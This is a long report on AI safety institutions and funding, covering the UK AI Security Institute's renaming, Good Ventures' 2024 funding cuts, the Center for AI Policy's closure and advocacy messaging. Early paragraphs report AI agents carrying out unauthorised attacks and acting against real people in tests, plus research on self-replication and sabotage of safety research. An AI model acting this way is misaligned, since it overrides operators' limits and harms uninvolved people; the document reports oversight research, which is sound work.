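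The institute continued to study AI's effects on society, under new labels and with somewhat different topics. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the four priorities its new resilience team chose: overreliance on AI in critical systems, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud, and instability in financial markets. Research on persuasion grew. The institute published a study in *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants, on what makes chatbots persuasive, and another large study on whether chatbots inform or mislead voters. Chris Summerfield, the Oxford neuroscientist whom the AI Safety Institute hired in early 2024 to lead its work on societal impacts, was still the institute's research director in 2026.

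The institute's work on loss of control grew most clearly, which few observers expected. On the day of the renaming, Meyer (2025) wrote in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on AI "running amok". Two months later, the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet without human help. By 2026 its staff were testing whether models would sabotage safety research. They also found that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. The institute also disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations without permission.

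The language around this work did change. The institute funds outside alignment research through the Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* describes the goal as preventing AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security". The technical problem is the same one the field had worked on for years under the name of safety, though someone who had never heard of the old institute might take the work for a defence programme.

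The grants followed a similar course. In October 2024 the institute had invited applications for up to £200,000 to study systemic risks, and Meyer notes that the topics included biased AI in transport and emergency services. This programme continued after the renaming, and the institute announced 20 winners in April 2025. It then opened a £5 million Challenge Fund, which Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes in terms of misuse, the protection of critical systems and public confidence. The larger Alignment Project had £27 million from the institute and its partners in February 2026, and funded 60 projects.

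It is harder to tell how the regular budget changed, though the renaming clearly did not lead to a cut. When the government founded the institute, it promised to keep funding at the level planned for 2024–25 until the end of the decade if the need remained, but the founding paper did not give a figure. In 2026 the AI Security Institute put its funding at £66 million a year. That October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120 million, nearly two years' worth of the regular budget.

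### How well the critics' predictions held up

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from its own institute's scope. He told The Independent that a whole range of harms the government had promised to tackle could go unaddressed as a result. He warned that neglecting them could turn the public against AI, and cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain.

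Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "downgrade" of ethics. He argued that security and transparency reinforce each other, and that if the government stopped asking what data goes into AI models, the largest internet platforms would decide for themselves. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected instead to the UK institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory, citing serious risks in using such AI systems for national security at all.

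Birtwistle was right about bias. The Fairness Innovation Challenge is a weak substitute, since it supports remedies for discrimination, while the institute can examine leading models before anyone else uses them. His broader worry about harms to society has mostly not come true. Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at Nottingham, repeated it nine months after the renaming, writing in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that the new agenda seemed to leave little room for research on societal resilience and human influence. But both are among the six risks on that agenda, which describes societal resilience as a new activity for 2025, and the institute has since published on both.

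In its defence, the department said the institute now had a "crystal clear" mandate to work on the most serious risks. The founding paper contains a good argument for this focus, which is that only governments can run some tests related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Universities and charities can test a chatbot for class bias without access to secrets, so a public body with few specialists should arguably use them for work that nobody else can do.

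That argument justifies giving bias a low priority, which the institute had already done. It doesn't really explain why ministers needed to rule the subject out in public. The career-advice test used simple made-up profiles, and a staff of more than 100 could probably repeat something like it on each new model with little effort. The announcement seems to have been at least partly about how the institute looked to outsiders.

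### Whether Britain was accommodating Washington

Meyer thought the change "appears to be part of" a British strategy of falling into lockstep with Trump, and Rachovitsa also sees alignment with new American priorities. Britain had reasons to want good relations with the United States. Most of the leading models the institute tests come from American companies, which cooperate voluntarily, and its research agenda lists the US government among the main audiences for its findings.

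Ministers' promise that the institute would not work on freedom of speech is the most suggestive detail. The promise was odd because the institute had no free-speech programme to close. It makes more sense as reassurance to people who suspected that AI safety was a cover for censorship, a complaint Lutnick later made when he renamed the American centre.

On the other hand, Britain acted before the Americans rewrote NIST's research agreement or renamed their own centre. Ministers could not have been copying either step, though they may have been anticipating what the new administration would like. They also had domestic reasons. A month earlier the government had published a plan to make AI a source of economic growth, and a security body fits that plan more easily than one whose name suggests that AI is unsafe. Kyle told Onwurah that the change met "public expectations", but he cited no survey.

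The institute's later output is also evidence that it did not greatly change its research to suit Washington. It expanded its work on loss of control after Vance's speech in Paris, and it published a study of chatbots and voters. An institute trying to give Washington the research it wanted would have had obvious reasons to cut the first and avoid the second.

The evidence that American pressure influenced the British decision is weak, consisting only of the timing and a strange choice of words. No order or admission has come to light, and no official, named or unnamed, has described such pressure. The research agenda acknowledges that the programme changed partly in response to "government and international priorities", but almost any public body could write that. Ministers probably had Washington in mind when they chose how to describe the institute. It is much less likely that Washington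 shaped what the scientists studied, except by making it easier to stop studying bias.

The evidence that Britain and the United States acted together is somewhat stronger for the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024. Rachovitsa writes that the two countries proposed renaming the network and that the proposal was rejected. She quotes the director of South Korea's institute as saying that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". By December 2025, however, Beaumont was calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. As in Britain, the work continued after "safety" was dropped from the name, and the network held a meeting on evaluation methods in Seoul in July 2026.

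### Whether a new label can protect old work

The institute kept studying loss of control partly because Kyle defined security loosely. The founding paper had defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks. Under that definition, an AI system that escapes its operators without any attacker would be outside a security institute's remit. Kyle spoke instead of "serious AI risks with security implications", and told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves". The scientists could fit most of their existing work under that description, but it is very hard to present a chatbot that steers poorer teenagers away from diplomacy as a threat to national security.

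By late 2026 the government was basing policy on this research. On 29 November the institute's directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations". The next day Burnham, a Labour prime minister, read from the letter to a parliamentary committee and credited his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak with founding the institute, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the institute will publish details of new international standards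 before the next G20 meeting.

The letter's warning suited Burnham, who had already promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's G20 agenda, so it does not show that the institute would be free to deliver unwelcome news. The new name also does not fully explain the institute's good fortune. Burnham told the committee that Britain's cyber agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and the government would probably have paid for more testing in response, whatever the institute was called. The American centre also dropped "safety" from its name, but it still has a small budget and no permanent director.

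An Act of Parliament setting out the institute's duties would protect its work more reliably than its name does. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards the "power and independence" it needed. Two years later it was still a research organisation inside the technology department. Kyle removed bias from its remit with an announcement, and without such a law a later minister could remove loss of control the same way.

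## How a major donor's concerns limit what gets funded

A private donor can take a topic off nonprofits' agendas by not renewing their grants, much as British ministers took bias off their institute's agenda with an announcement. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has mattered far more to AI safety than any other donor. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through a foundation called Good Ventures, which had $7.94 billion in assets in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. In June 2024 the foundation stopped funding several topics. Moskovitz then argued publicly about the reasons with people who had lost funding, which donors rarely do.

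### How a grant reaches an AI safety group

An AI safety group can't apply directly to Good Ventures. When it published its figures for 2023, Good Ventures had no full-time staff and accepted no unsolicited requests. It relied on two outside organisations to find grants. The one that covered AI safety was Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

A group might answer one of Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals, or a grant officer there might approach it first. The officer investigates and makes the case to colleagues. If they agree, Open Philanthropy recommends the grant to Good Ventures, which decides whether to pay. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the LessWrong forum, says that Good Ventures used to reject almost nothing. For years, Open Philanthropy's staff therefore had most of the power over grants, as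 long as Moskovitz and Tuna trusted their judgement.

In 2023 Good Ventures paid out $575 million on Open Philanthropy's advice, for every cause from malaria to AI. For AI safety alone, the *AI safety funder bulletin* gives estimates for the main private funders:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60M | $350M |
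| OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $30M |
| Six smaller funders together | $29M | $50M |
| Coefficient Giving's share of the total | 72% | 56% |

These figures are best guesses from public information, and some money may be counted twice because funders also give to one another. They leave out what governments and AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025, across all causes. Even so, a nonprofit that could not get money through Coefficient Giving in 2025 had to compete for little more than a quarter of what private funders gave.

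### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

On 14 June 2024, Alexander Berger, the head of Open Philanthropy, posted *An update from Good Ventures* on the main EA forum. It announced that Good Ventures was leaving a handful of "sub-causes" and by default would not take on new causes in the near term. The sub-causes made up less than 5% of the foundation's annual giving. Based on 2023 figures, 5% would be about $29 million a year.

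Good Ventures explained that working on so many things had "stretched us too thin", and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders believed in more and had time for. It stressed that it had made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It admitted that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good.

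Neither organisation published a list of the topics. Forum users compiled one from what grantees had heard. It covered wild animals, farmed invertebrates such as shrimp, gene editing, and digital minds. Several rationalist organisations also lost their funding, including Lightcone and two summer programmes for talented students. No area lost more than 10% of its money, but a small topic within one could lose nearly all of its own.

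Research on digital minds is about whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Berger gave it as an example of a topic that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures did not plan to fund. Good Ventures was therefore mostly declining to start new work rather than ending an existing programme, though some existing work probably lost funding too. Rethink Priorities, a research group that had lost its funding for work on shrimp and wild animals, estimated that it had also lost significant funding for research on digital sentience, but called this estimate speculative.

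### What Moskovitz gave as the reasons

Moskovitz answered critics at length under Berger's post. He later deleted his account, so his comments now appear as anonymous, as do some by other people. A copy of his profile page under his name confirms that he wrote several of the most important comments. The evidence that he wrote the others is that users replied to him by name or quoted him elsewhere.

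Moskovitz's main argument was that he was short of energy rather than money. Every cause took some of his energy, and he found this harder to spare when he lacked conviction. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time, for example, without being convinced that it deserved attention ahead of chickens, cows and pigs, and he preferred to leave it to someone who felt strongly about it. He also described "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work", and called that work a stressful side job that year. In another comment he listed attention, stress and political influence among the limits reached before capital runs out.

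Moskovitz also felt responsible for what grantees did with his money. In 2019 Good Ventures funded a group for unrelated work, and the group later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city blamed him, and a public statement helped only a little. The experience made him doubt a proposal to give money to an independent fund and let it make the unpopular choices, because he thought critics would trace the grants back to him anyway.

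Moskovitz also saw responsibility as a moral matter. He wrote that he did not want to find "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed" and then learn that he had paid for the platform. He blamed the rationalist habit of "decoupling", or judging an idea separately from its associations and its proponent's other beliefs. He thought this made room for fringe opinions, even in spaces that rationalists did not run. He wrote that he could not control what norms the EA community chose, but he could control "whether I fuel it".

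Moskovitz repeatedly objected when critics summarised his concerns as worry about public relations. He called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame" because it left out the work of understanding, defending and taking responsibility for grants. Another forum user noted that most of the bad press about EA in the previous year had concerned topics Good Ventures was still funding, especially the risk of extinction from AI. This supports Moskovitz, since a foundation that cared only about its image would have cut those topics first.

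But reputation was clearly part of the reason. When Habryka guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna disliked grants that might hurt their public image or seemed "weird", Moskovitz replied that this was basically right, though he thought the harm fell on the whole movement and not just on the two of them. He said he believed all the dropped topics were valuable, at least in expectation. He first explained dropping digital minds by saying that such research encourages people to think AI safety is about machines waking up, as in the *Terminator* films. He soon withdrew that explanation, saying that readers had misunderstood it, and wrote that he did think digital minds deserved moral concern. He hoped a different funder would pay for the research and deal with the public questions about it.

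Only some of these reasons reflect pressure. A donor who would rather fund work on chickens than on insects, or who refuses to pay for speakers he despises, is acting on his own values. Fear of political retribution is pressure on the donor, and it affects grantees too if he drops them because of it. Work on digital minds is the clearest case of reputational caution, because Moskovitz thought it was worth doing but preferred not to be the one funding it.

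### Habryka's charges and Open Philanthropy's replies

Habryka's most serious charge was that Good Ventures had drawn up a blacklist. He believed it now refused to fund any group linked to certain ideas or communities, even for good work on topics it still supported. Lightcone could no longer get a grant, although it worked on AI safety, which remained a priority. Habryka cited an email he had received and conversations with several Open Philanthropy employees, whom he did not name.

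Moskovitz largely conceded the point. He wrote that he had tried to make finer distinctions and failed, and that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed". He said he could not know every grantee, had disagreed with too many outcomes to trust the community by default, and no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. Habryka thanked him for the clarification and said he would not describe the original announcement as lying.

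Habryka made a second charge in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode in which Timothy Telleen-Lawton and a co-host interviewed him. He thought Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation between mid-2023 and early 2024. After that, Habryka argued, a project had to be *obviously* low in reputational risk to get funding, because Open Philanthropy's employees had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to send a speaker but wrote a response, which the hosts read out at the end.

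Part of this charge is well supported. Berger wrote in June 2024 that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any grant that might use up Good Ventures' limited time. He later agreed that his staff would be unable to make a "non-trivial" part of their most valuable grants, though he was not ready to call the change huge. His statements confirm that contact with the donor was scarce and that staff had to ration it, but not that they were mainly screening for reputation.

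The fullest reply came from Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy and posts online as lukeprog. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), he wrote that most of the guesses he had heard about why a group was turned down were wrong. Open Philanthropy also advised more than 20 other donors, and in the previous year it had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from them to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. He considered Good Ventures among the most flexible of the AI funders he advised. He also said that it funded many people who disagreed with Open Philanthropy, and that several grantees regularly criticised the leading AI companies.

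Habryka answered that the other donors were too small to matter, because Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue. According to Berger's 2026 letter, donors other than Good Ventures gave over $200 million in 2025, more than double the previous year, while the total rose by over half to more than $1 billion. These figures imply that Good Ventures supplied roughly 85% or more of the total in 2024. Habryka wanted to leave out grants that other donors would have made anyway, which would raise Good Ventures' share. His number was probably too high, but he was right that no other donor could have replaced Good Ventures.

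### Limits on right-of-centre AI policy work

In 2024 Habryka also claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center". He said this was because Moskovitz, a large donor to the Democratic Party, did not want to be associated with the right. If this is true, any policy group that depended on Good Ventures, including those that had not lost money, would have a reason to avoid associating with Republicans, which could help turn AI safety into a partisan cause.

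Muehlhauser's post in November 2024 described work with conservative audiences as "especially urgent and neglected" and said that Open Philanthropy recommended it to several funders. It did not at first mention any limit on what Good Ventures would fund. A reader noticed that the post did not name Good Ventures among those funders and asked about it. Five days later, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy some time ago that it was not the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He called the boundaries fuzzy and said they were far less strict than Habryka claimed. Another reader asked which kinds he meant but got no answer in the thread.

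This testimony comes from a named witness and goes against the witness's own interest, so the limit almost certainly existed. Habryka's stronger claim is less well supported. Good Ventures paid for fellows from Horizon, a programme that places policy staff with both parties, and Open Philanthropy supported a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union in 2021. Habryka had a chatbot search Open Philanthropy's list of 2024 grants for right-leaning American political groups, and reported that it found none. But a matching search for left-leaning groups found mostly housing campaigners and charities for animals and global health, so Open Philanthropy may simply have funded few openly political groups of any kind.

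Muehlhauser also argued that the limit made little practical difference. He said other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for right-of-centre work on AI risk, and that his team had searched for years without finding many projects good enough to support. Habryka thought Open Philanthropy had partly caused the shortage, because earlier choices had cut its staff off from the people who might have started such projects. Both may be right. Muehlhauser acknowledged that most people in AI governance were left of centre and mainly knew others on the left, and a field like that will produce few conservative proposals even if money is available. Yet a conservative considering founding a group in early 2024 would probably have heard that the largest funder was not interested, and would not have known about the other donors.

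Nobody has published what Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy, and Moskovitz did not explain this limit in the comments posted under his name. The partisan motive is Habryka's inference.

### How a cautious grant officer turns down too much

A hypothetical example shows how a donor's mild dislikes can have a large effect. A grant officer has 100 good proposals. Sixty are conventional, and the donor will be happy with all of them. The other 40 are a little odd. The donor would approve 30 of these and refuse 10 after a close look, but the officer cannot predict which. The donor pays for whatever the officer recommends and finds out about any problems later.

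The donor has time to discuss only eight of the odd proposals, and approves six. The officer must decide alone about the remaining 32. Suppose that each grant the donor is glad to have made is worth one point to the officer, and that each grant the donor regrets costs five, because it damages the donor's trust in every later recommendation. Each odd proposal has a three-in-four chance of pleasing the donor, so recommending one is worth, on average:

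0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.5 points

The officer therefore rejects all 32, although the donor would have approved 24 of them. As a result, 66 proposals get funding instead of 90. The donor personally turned down only two, so they may wonder why people call them restrictive.

With these numbers, the officer will recommend an unusual proposal only if the risk of a regretted grant is below one in six. More meetings with the donor would help, and so would a more forgiving donor. If a regretted grant lost two points instead of five, the average would rise to +0.25 and the officer would recommend all 32 proposals, about eight of which the donor would regret.

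The losses also grow over time. By the following year, half of the 40 groups with unusual plans may have heard that applying is pointless, or have dropped the unusual part. The officer then rejects fewer proposals, so the records make the funder look more open than before.

Berger's higher bar for grants that needed Good Ventures' time works the same way, but nobody outside knows how many grants it stopped. The example also assumes that the donor can spot a bad grant after a conversation. In Moskovitz's experience, his first impressions did not predict which grants he would regret. If so, better communication would have saved fewer projects than Habryka thought, and a donor who hated bad surprises might still have chosen a broad rule.

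### The partial reversal and funding in 2026

On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again consider some of the work it had ruled out. Good Ventures was now open to work on digital minds, and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term future, case by case. Open Philanthropy did not mention insects, wild animals or rationalist groups in the notice. It played down the change, saying it already worked with more donors and could direct money to good projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures.

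Neither organisation explained why the foundation had changed its mind. There are two possible explanations, both based only on timing. A group with no Republican contacts had become less useful after Trump returned to office. Moskovitz's national political work, which had worried him during the 2024 campaign, may also have taken up less of his time.

Funding for AI safety has since grown fast. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its commitments to technical AI safety, security and training new people rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the officer who investigated it. A $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute took 12 days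 from the first conversation.

Faster approval should reduce the kind of over-caution in the hypothetical example, at least inside Coefficient Giving. The effect on the last step is less clear, because Coefficient Giving does not describe how Good Ventures now decides. Berger's letter says the organisation must not lose its "willingness to bet on neglected (and sometimes weird) topics" as it grows. But the main shortage is now grant officers, and a busy officer may still prefer proposals that are easy to defend.

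Some of Habryka's more pessimistic guesses have not come true. In 2024 he thought, though he was quite unsure, that Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy. In 2026 Open Philanthropy's grant officers recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Habryka had also guessed that criticising Moskovitz in public would make a grant less likely. Yet Moskovitz was among the first donors to Lightcone Commons, a fund Habryka launched in 2026, along with Tallinn and others, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. The fund expects to distribute about $20 million in its first year. Moskovitz may still dislike parts of the rationalist community, but the argument evidently did not stop him from backing Habryka's fund.

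Digital minds research has other supporters, including Longview, which runs a fund for it. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* describes private reports that go only to donors, so that Longview's funds can back riskier or confidential projects. This privacy gets around reputational caution but makes it harder for outsiders to see which topics are funded.

### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

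The Center for AI Policy was a small Washington group that lobbied Congress for strict laws on AI. It wanted the government to license the most powerful systems after independent audits, and it talked openly about catastrophe when many groups preferred gentler language. In two years it held 406 meetings with congressional staff and got three offices to accept changes to draft bills. It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money.

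There is little evidence that this was another case of a cautious donor dropping an outspoken group. Open Philanthropy had not withdrawn funding from the centre, and no witness has said that Moskovitz objected to it. The centre's known supporters included Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, which backed it more than once.

A former employee gave three explanations for the closure in a published account, without claiming to know how much each mattered. The first is that the centre may not have been effective enough. It hired too quickly and put people in jobs that did not suit them, and two members of the founding team left early, partly because of disagreements about direction. The other two explanations concern funders, who the employee believed were biased towards research and demanded too much of groups that lobby.

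When the employee started writing, they believed that funders broadly opposed advocacy. Several people who knew the funding world replied that the centre's own failings were the main problem, and the employee came to give those failings more weight. This change of view makes the account more credible, because a former employee has good reason to blame someone else.

There is still good evidence that advocacy gets little money. The employee's best guess was about $20 million out of $800 million a year, or 2.5%, though the share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 15%. At the time, Open Philanthropy's public records listed one large grant to an advocacy group of this type, Americans for Responsible Innovation. Caution about reputation may be part of the reason, because a clumsy lobbyist can turn a whole political party against a cause. In 2024, a forum user interested in policy claimed that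 Open Philanthropy had tried to hold back several people who wanted to explain AI risk bluntly to politicians, on the grounds that they were too inexperienced, but thought this had become less common.

The preference for research also has ordinary explanations. American tax law gives donors no deduction for gifts to groups that mainly lobby, and many foundations cannot fund such groups. Muehlhauser said in 2024 that Open Philanthropy was unsure which risks were worst and what would reduce them, so it mostly paid for training and basic knowledge. The employee also estimated that major funders employ four times as many academic researchers as advocacy specialists. This suggests that staff backgrounds contribute to the preference, because people tend to see merit in the kind of work they have done themselves.

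If Good Ventures' worries had been the main obstacle, donors who did not share them should have filled the gap. Tallinn's fund tried, but the others gave too little or nothing, and several of them had never made a lobbying grant. The centre's closure is therefore better evidence of a shared preference for research than of one man's influence.

### A donor's right to choose

Moskovitz and Tuna do not owe anyone a grant. They have given away a great deal of their own money, and few people would want donors to pay for work they object to. Good Ventures told the affected grantees before it told the public, and it encouraged other donors to step in. Some of the forum's users saw the change as healthy, because a project is probably better off with a backer who believes in it.

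This argument works well in a field with many donors. If one of 20 equal funders refuses to pay for research on digital minds, researchers can go to the other 19. But when one funder provides 72% of the money, its personal preferences come close to being rules for everyone. Moskovitz disliked being in this position. He wrote that his apparent power came "from not having alternate funding sources" rather than from formal control, and that people blamed him even for things he did not do.

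A dominant donor might therefore have a duty to tell the field what it won't fund, even if it has no duty to fund anyone. The reader who questioned Muehlhauser argued that Good Ventures should say plainly that it declines conservative projects, because people were choosing careers and founding organisations without knowing this. He didn't object to the policy itself. Someone who learns that the main funder won't support a topic can look for other funders, or take a well-paid job and donate to work on the topic.

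Moskovitz replied that explanations had made things worse. He had found that each new detail gave people in EA more to argue with, so he chose to "be less legible instead". That was understandable after years of criticism, but it probably increased the caution he said he did not want. When the list of unwelcome topics is secret, groups have to guess what is on it, and those with staff to pay will guess conservatively and avoid other topics too. Habryka told Moskovitz that people at Open Philanthropy and elsewhere were already holding back. Moskovitz accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions" and promised to try to reduce it, but he said he was relying on Habryka's impression, so his admission does not independently confirm the effect.

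### Whether more donors would mean less caution

Everyone in the argument said they wanted more large donors, but they disagreed about how to attract them. Moskovitz thought EA had become less appealing to other funders as it took on stranger causes. Habryka thought the stranger ideas attracted funders, since they had brought Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb to the field. He also complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from building grant programmes meant to bring in new donors, and Moskovitz said he was sorry if that was so. The surge of new money in 2026 does not show who was right, because the AI boom has made many people both rich and worried about AI.

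Adding donors makes funding less cautious only if the donors have different concerns. Suppose four donors each have a 75% chance of rejecting an unusual project. If they decide independently, the chance that all four reject it is 0.75⁴, or about 32%, so the project has roughly a two-in-three chance of being funded. If they share the same worries and consult the same advisers, the chance that all four reject it stays close to 75%.

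Donors' worries may spread to other donors, because outsiders treat the field as one group and a grant by one donor can embarrass another. Moskovitz noted that having Sam Bankman-Fried as a rival funder gave no protection, and that after Bankman-Fried's fall some people described Moskovitz as a follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview. One participant in the forum debate argued that the field would have to choose between having many donors and being able to stop reckless grants that damage everyone's reputation. Cautious donors may respond by pressing bolder ones to hold back.

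Habryka worried that caution could spread less visibly, through shared grant officers. Even when handling a new donor's money, they would still be thinking about Good Ventures, which funds most of their work. He thought any new donor giving more than about $200 million should hire its own staff. Moskovitz was more hopeful that several donors could share one adviser without inheriting his limits, and he offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board.

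Events after 2024 support both of them to some extent. Longview took up digital minds, and another donor, the Navigation Fund, agreed to keep Rethink Priorities' insect research going through 2026. But Rethink Priorities' other wild animal and invertebrate projects had no secure replacement funding, and Tallinn's support was too small to save the Center for AI Policy.

New donors also have their own concerns. The OpenAI Foundation, which expects to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, owns a large part of OpenAI, one of the companies that safety groups criticise. It may be more willing to fund defences against biological weapons than a campaign to slow OpenAI down. Tallinn's priorities, by contrast, include speed limits and off-switches for AI.

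## How organisations adapt their message to the party in power

Even with funding, a safety group needs people in government to listen to it, and in Washington those people can change every two years. Republicans won the White House and both houses of Congress in November 2024, and Democrats won back both houses in November 2026. Many groups tried to sound more Republican between those elections.

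All lobbyists adjust their language to their audience, which is only a mild effect of pressure. The effect is more serious when a group argues for something it does not believe, or drops a proposal it still thinks is right, to suit the people in power.

### Why the methods of 2023 stopped working

In his February 2025 post *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described a method that had worked well two years earlier. Politicians knew little about AI and admitted it, so safety advocates could introduce them to leading scientists, who explained the technology and its dangers together. Leicht credits such meetings with persuading Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, to found the UK institute and hold the first AI safety summit.

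By 2025 politicians thought they understood AI, and their aides could look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, a bitterly contested California AI safety bill from 2024. A Republican who heard a safety proposal in conservative language might still remember that the Biden administration had wanted much the same thing.

Safety advocates also had few other ways to influence politicians. Polls showed support for regulation, but voters hardly ever named it as a priority. Congress sometimes passes technical measures while nobody is paying attention, but only if they carry little political risk, and many safety proposals carried more. Leicht thought AI safety suffered from the Democrats' defeat because it was linked with them, though the link was too weak for them to champion it.

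Meanwhile AI was improving fast. Leicht wrote in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* later in 2025 that many people in the field had concluded that extremely powerful AI might arrive during Trump's second term. If so, a group that could not get a hearing from this administration might never get one. Soon most policy proposals had "a stanza or two" on beating China or securing American leadership.

### Three ways to change a message

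Suppose a group wants independent experts to test powerful AI models before release because it fears people could lose control of the models. The group gets a meeting with a Republican senator who cares mainly about China.

| Practice | What the group tells the senator |
|---|---|
| Translating the same claim | An AI system that ignores its operators would be dangerous on a military network, so someone independent should test it first |
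| Choosing which true claims to stress | Testers could also look for hidden weaknesses in Chinese models (the group believes this but cares about it much less) |
| Arguing for what it does not believe | America must build the most powerful AI before China does, and testing will help it win (the group privately thinks that a race would make disaster more likely) |

A useful test is whether the group would say the same thing to the other party. It could repeat the point about military networks to any Democrat, and the point about Chinese models too, though the senator might misunderstand the group's main goal. It would not want a Democrat who favours a treaty with China to hear the argument about winning.

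Outsiders can't attend these meetings, but they can compare what a group says now with what it published when the other party was in power. This comparison won't expose a group that misleads both parties equally, and it may cast suspicion on a group that left out an argument only because one audience would find it dull.

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* (2025), Jess Whittlestone, who advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, similarly recommended proposals that reduce AI risks and "genuinely" serve a government's other goals, and opposed slipping safety measures in under false pretences. A group could defend all three of Whittlestone's examples to either party. One was using AI to develop vaccines, which would appeal to a government that wants growth and would also help against engineered diseases. The others were improving governments'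 ability to track what AI can do and preparing for emergencies such as AI-assisted attacks on power or water systems.

### What groups have said to different audiences

Leicht's evidence for the rush to "beat China" language is mostly his own observation. He referred readers who wanted examples to the comments that organisations had sent the administration on its AI Action Plan, but he named no group and did not compare any group's arguments before and after the election. He is well placed to notice such a change, but his account does not show how many groups made it. Some groups had warned about Chinese competition for years and would pass the test, though a group that wanted friendlier treaties with China would have more trouble.

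The best-documented changes in wording around the 2024 election are still those made by the American and British testing bodies. For nonprofits, it is easier to compare what one group told different audiences in 2026.

For example, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, ran advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, over the Great American AI Act. She and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had presented a draft of nearly 300 pages in mid-2026. According to Leicht, in *The Flood*, the bill would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into a federal law and strengthened the US testing centre. In return, it would have overridden many state AI laws (preemption). The advertisements did not discuss the safety measures. They linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with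 pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

ARI made a very different case in September, in a letter to the Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate. The letter, which ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations signed, opens with that summer's incidents involving AI agents. The 20 organisations describe "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" and ask for binding safety standards, compulsory independent audits and protection for state laws. The letter mentions national security once, does not mention China, and covers child safety in part of a sentence near the end.

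ARI's opposition to preemption passes the test because ARI made the same demand to both parties in one letter. The advertisements are a strong example of selective emphasis. As Leicht describes them, they told viewers that Trahan's draft threatened state laws, but not that it also contained rules on the dangers ARI later put first in its letter. Leicht admits that he liked the draft, so he is not neutral, and a 30-second advertisement cannot cover everything. ARI may also have believed that the draft would make people less safe overall.

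Some messages are openly meant for one party. Shaunna Thomas runs Guardrails Alliance, a campaign group that tech workers helped to fund. She told Axios that Republican leaders were at odds with most Americans on AI, which made the issue "a very important place for Democrats". Thomas may well believe this, but it was unlikely to win over Republicans, and it meant that Guardrails had sided with the Democrats.

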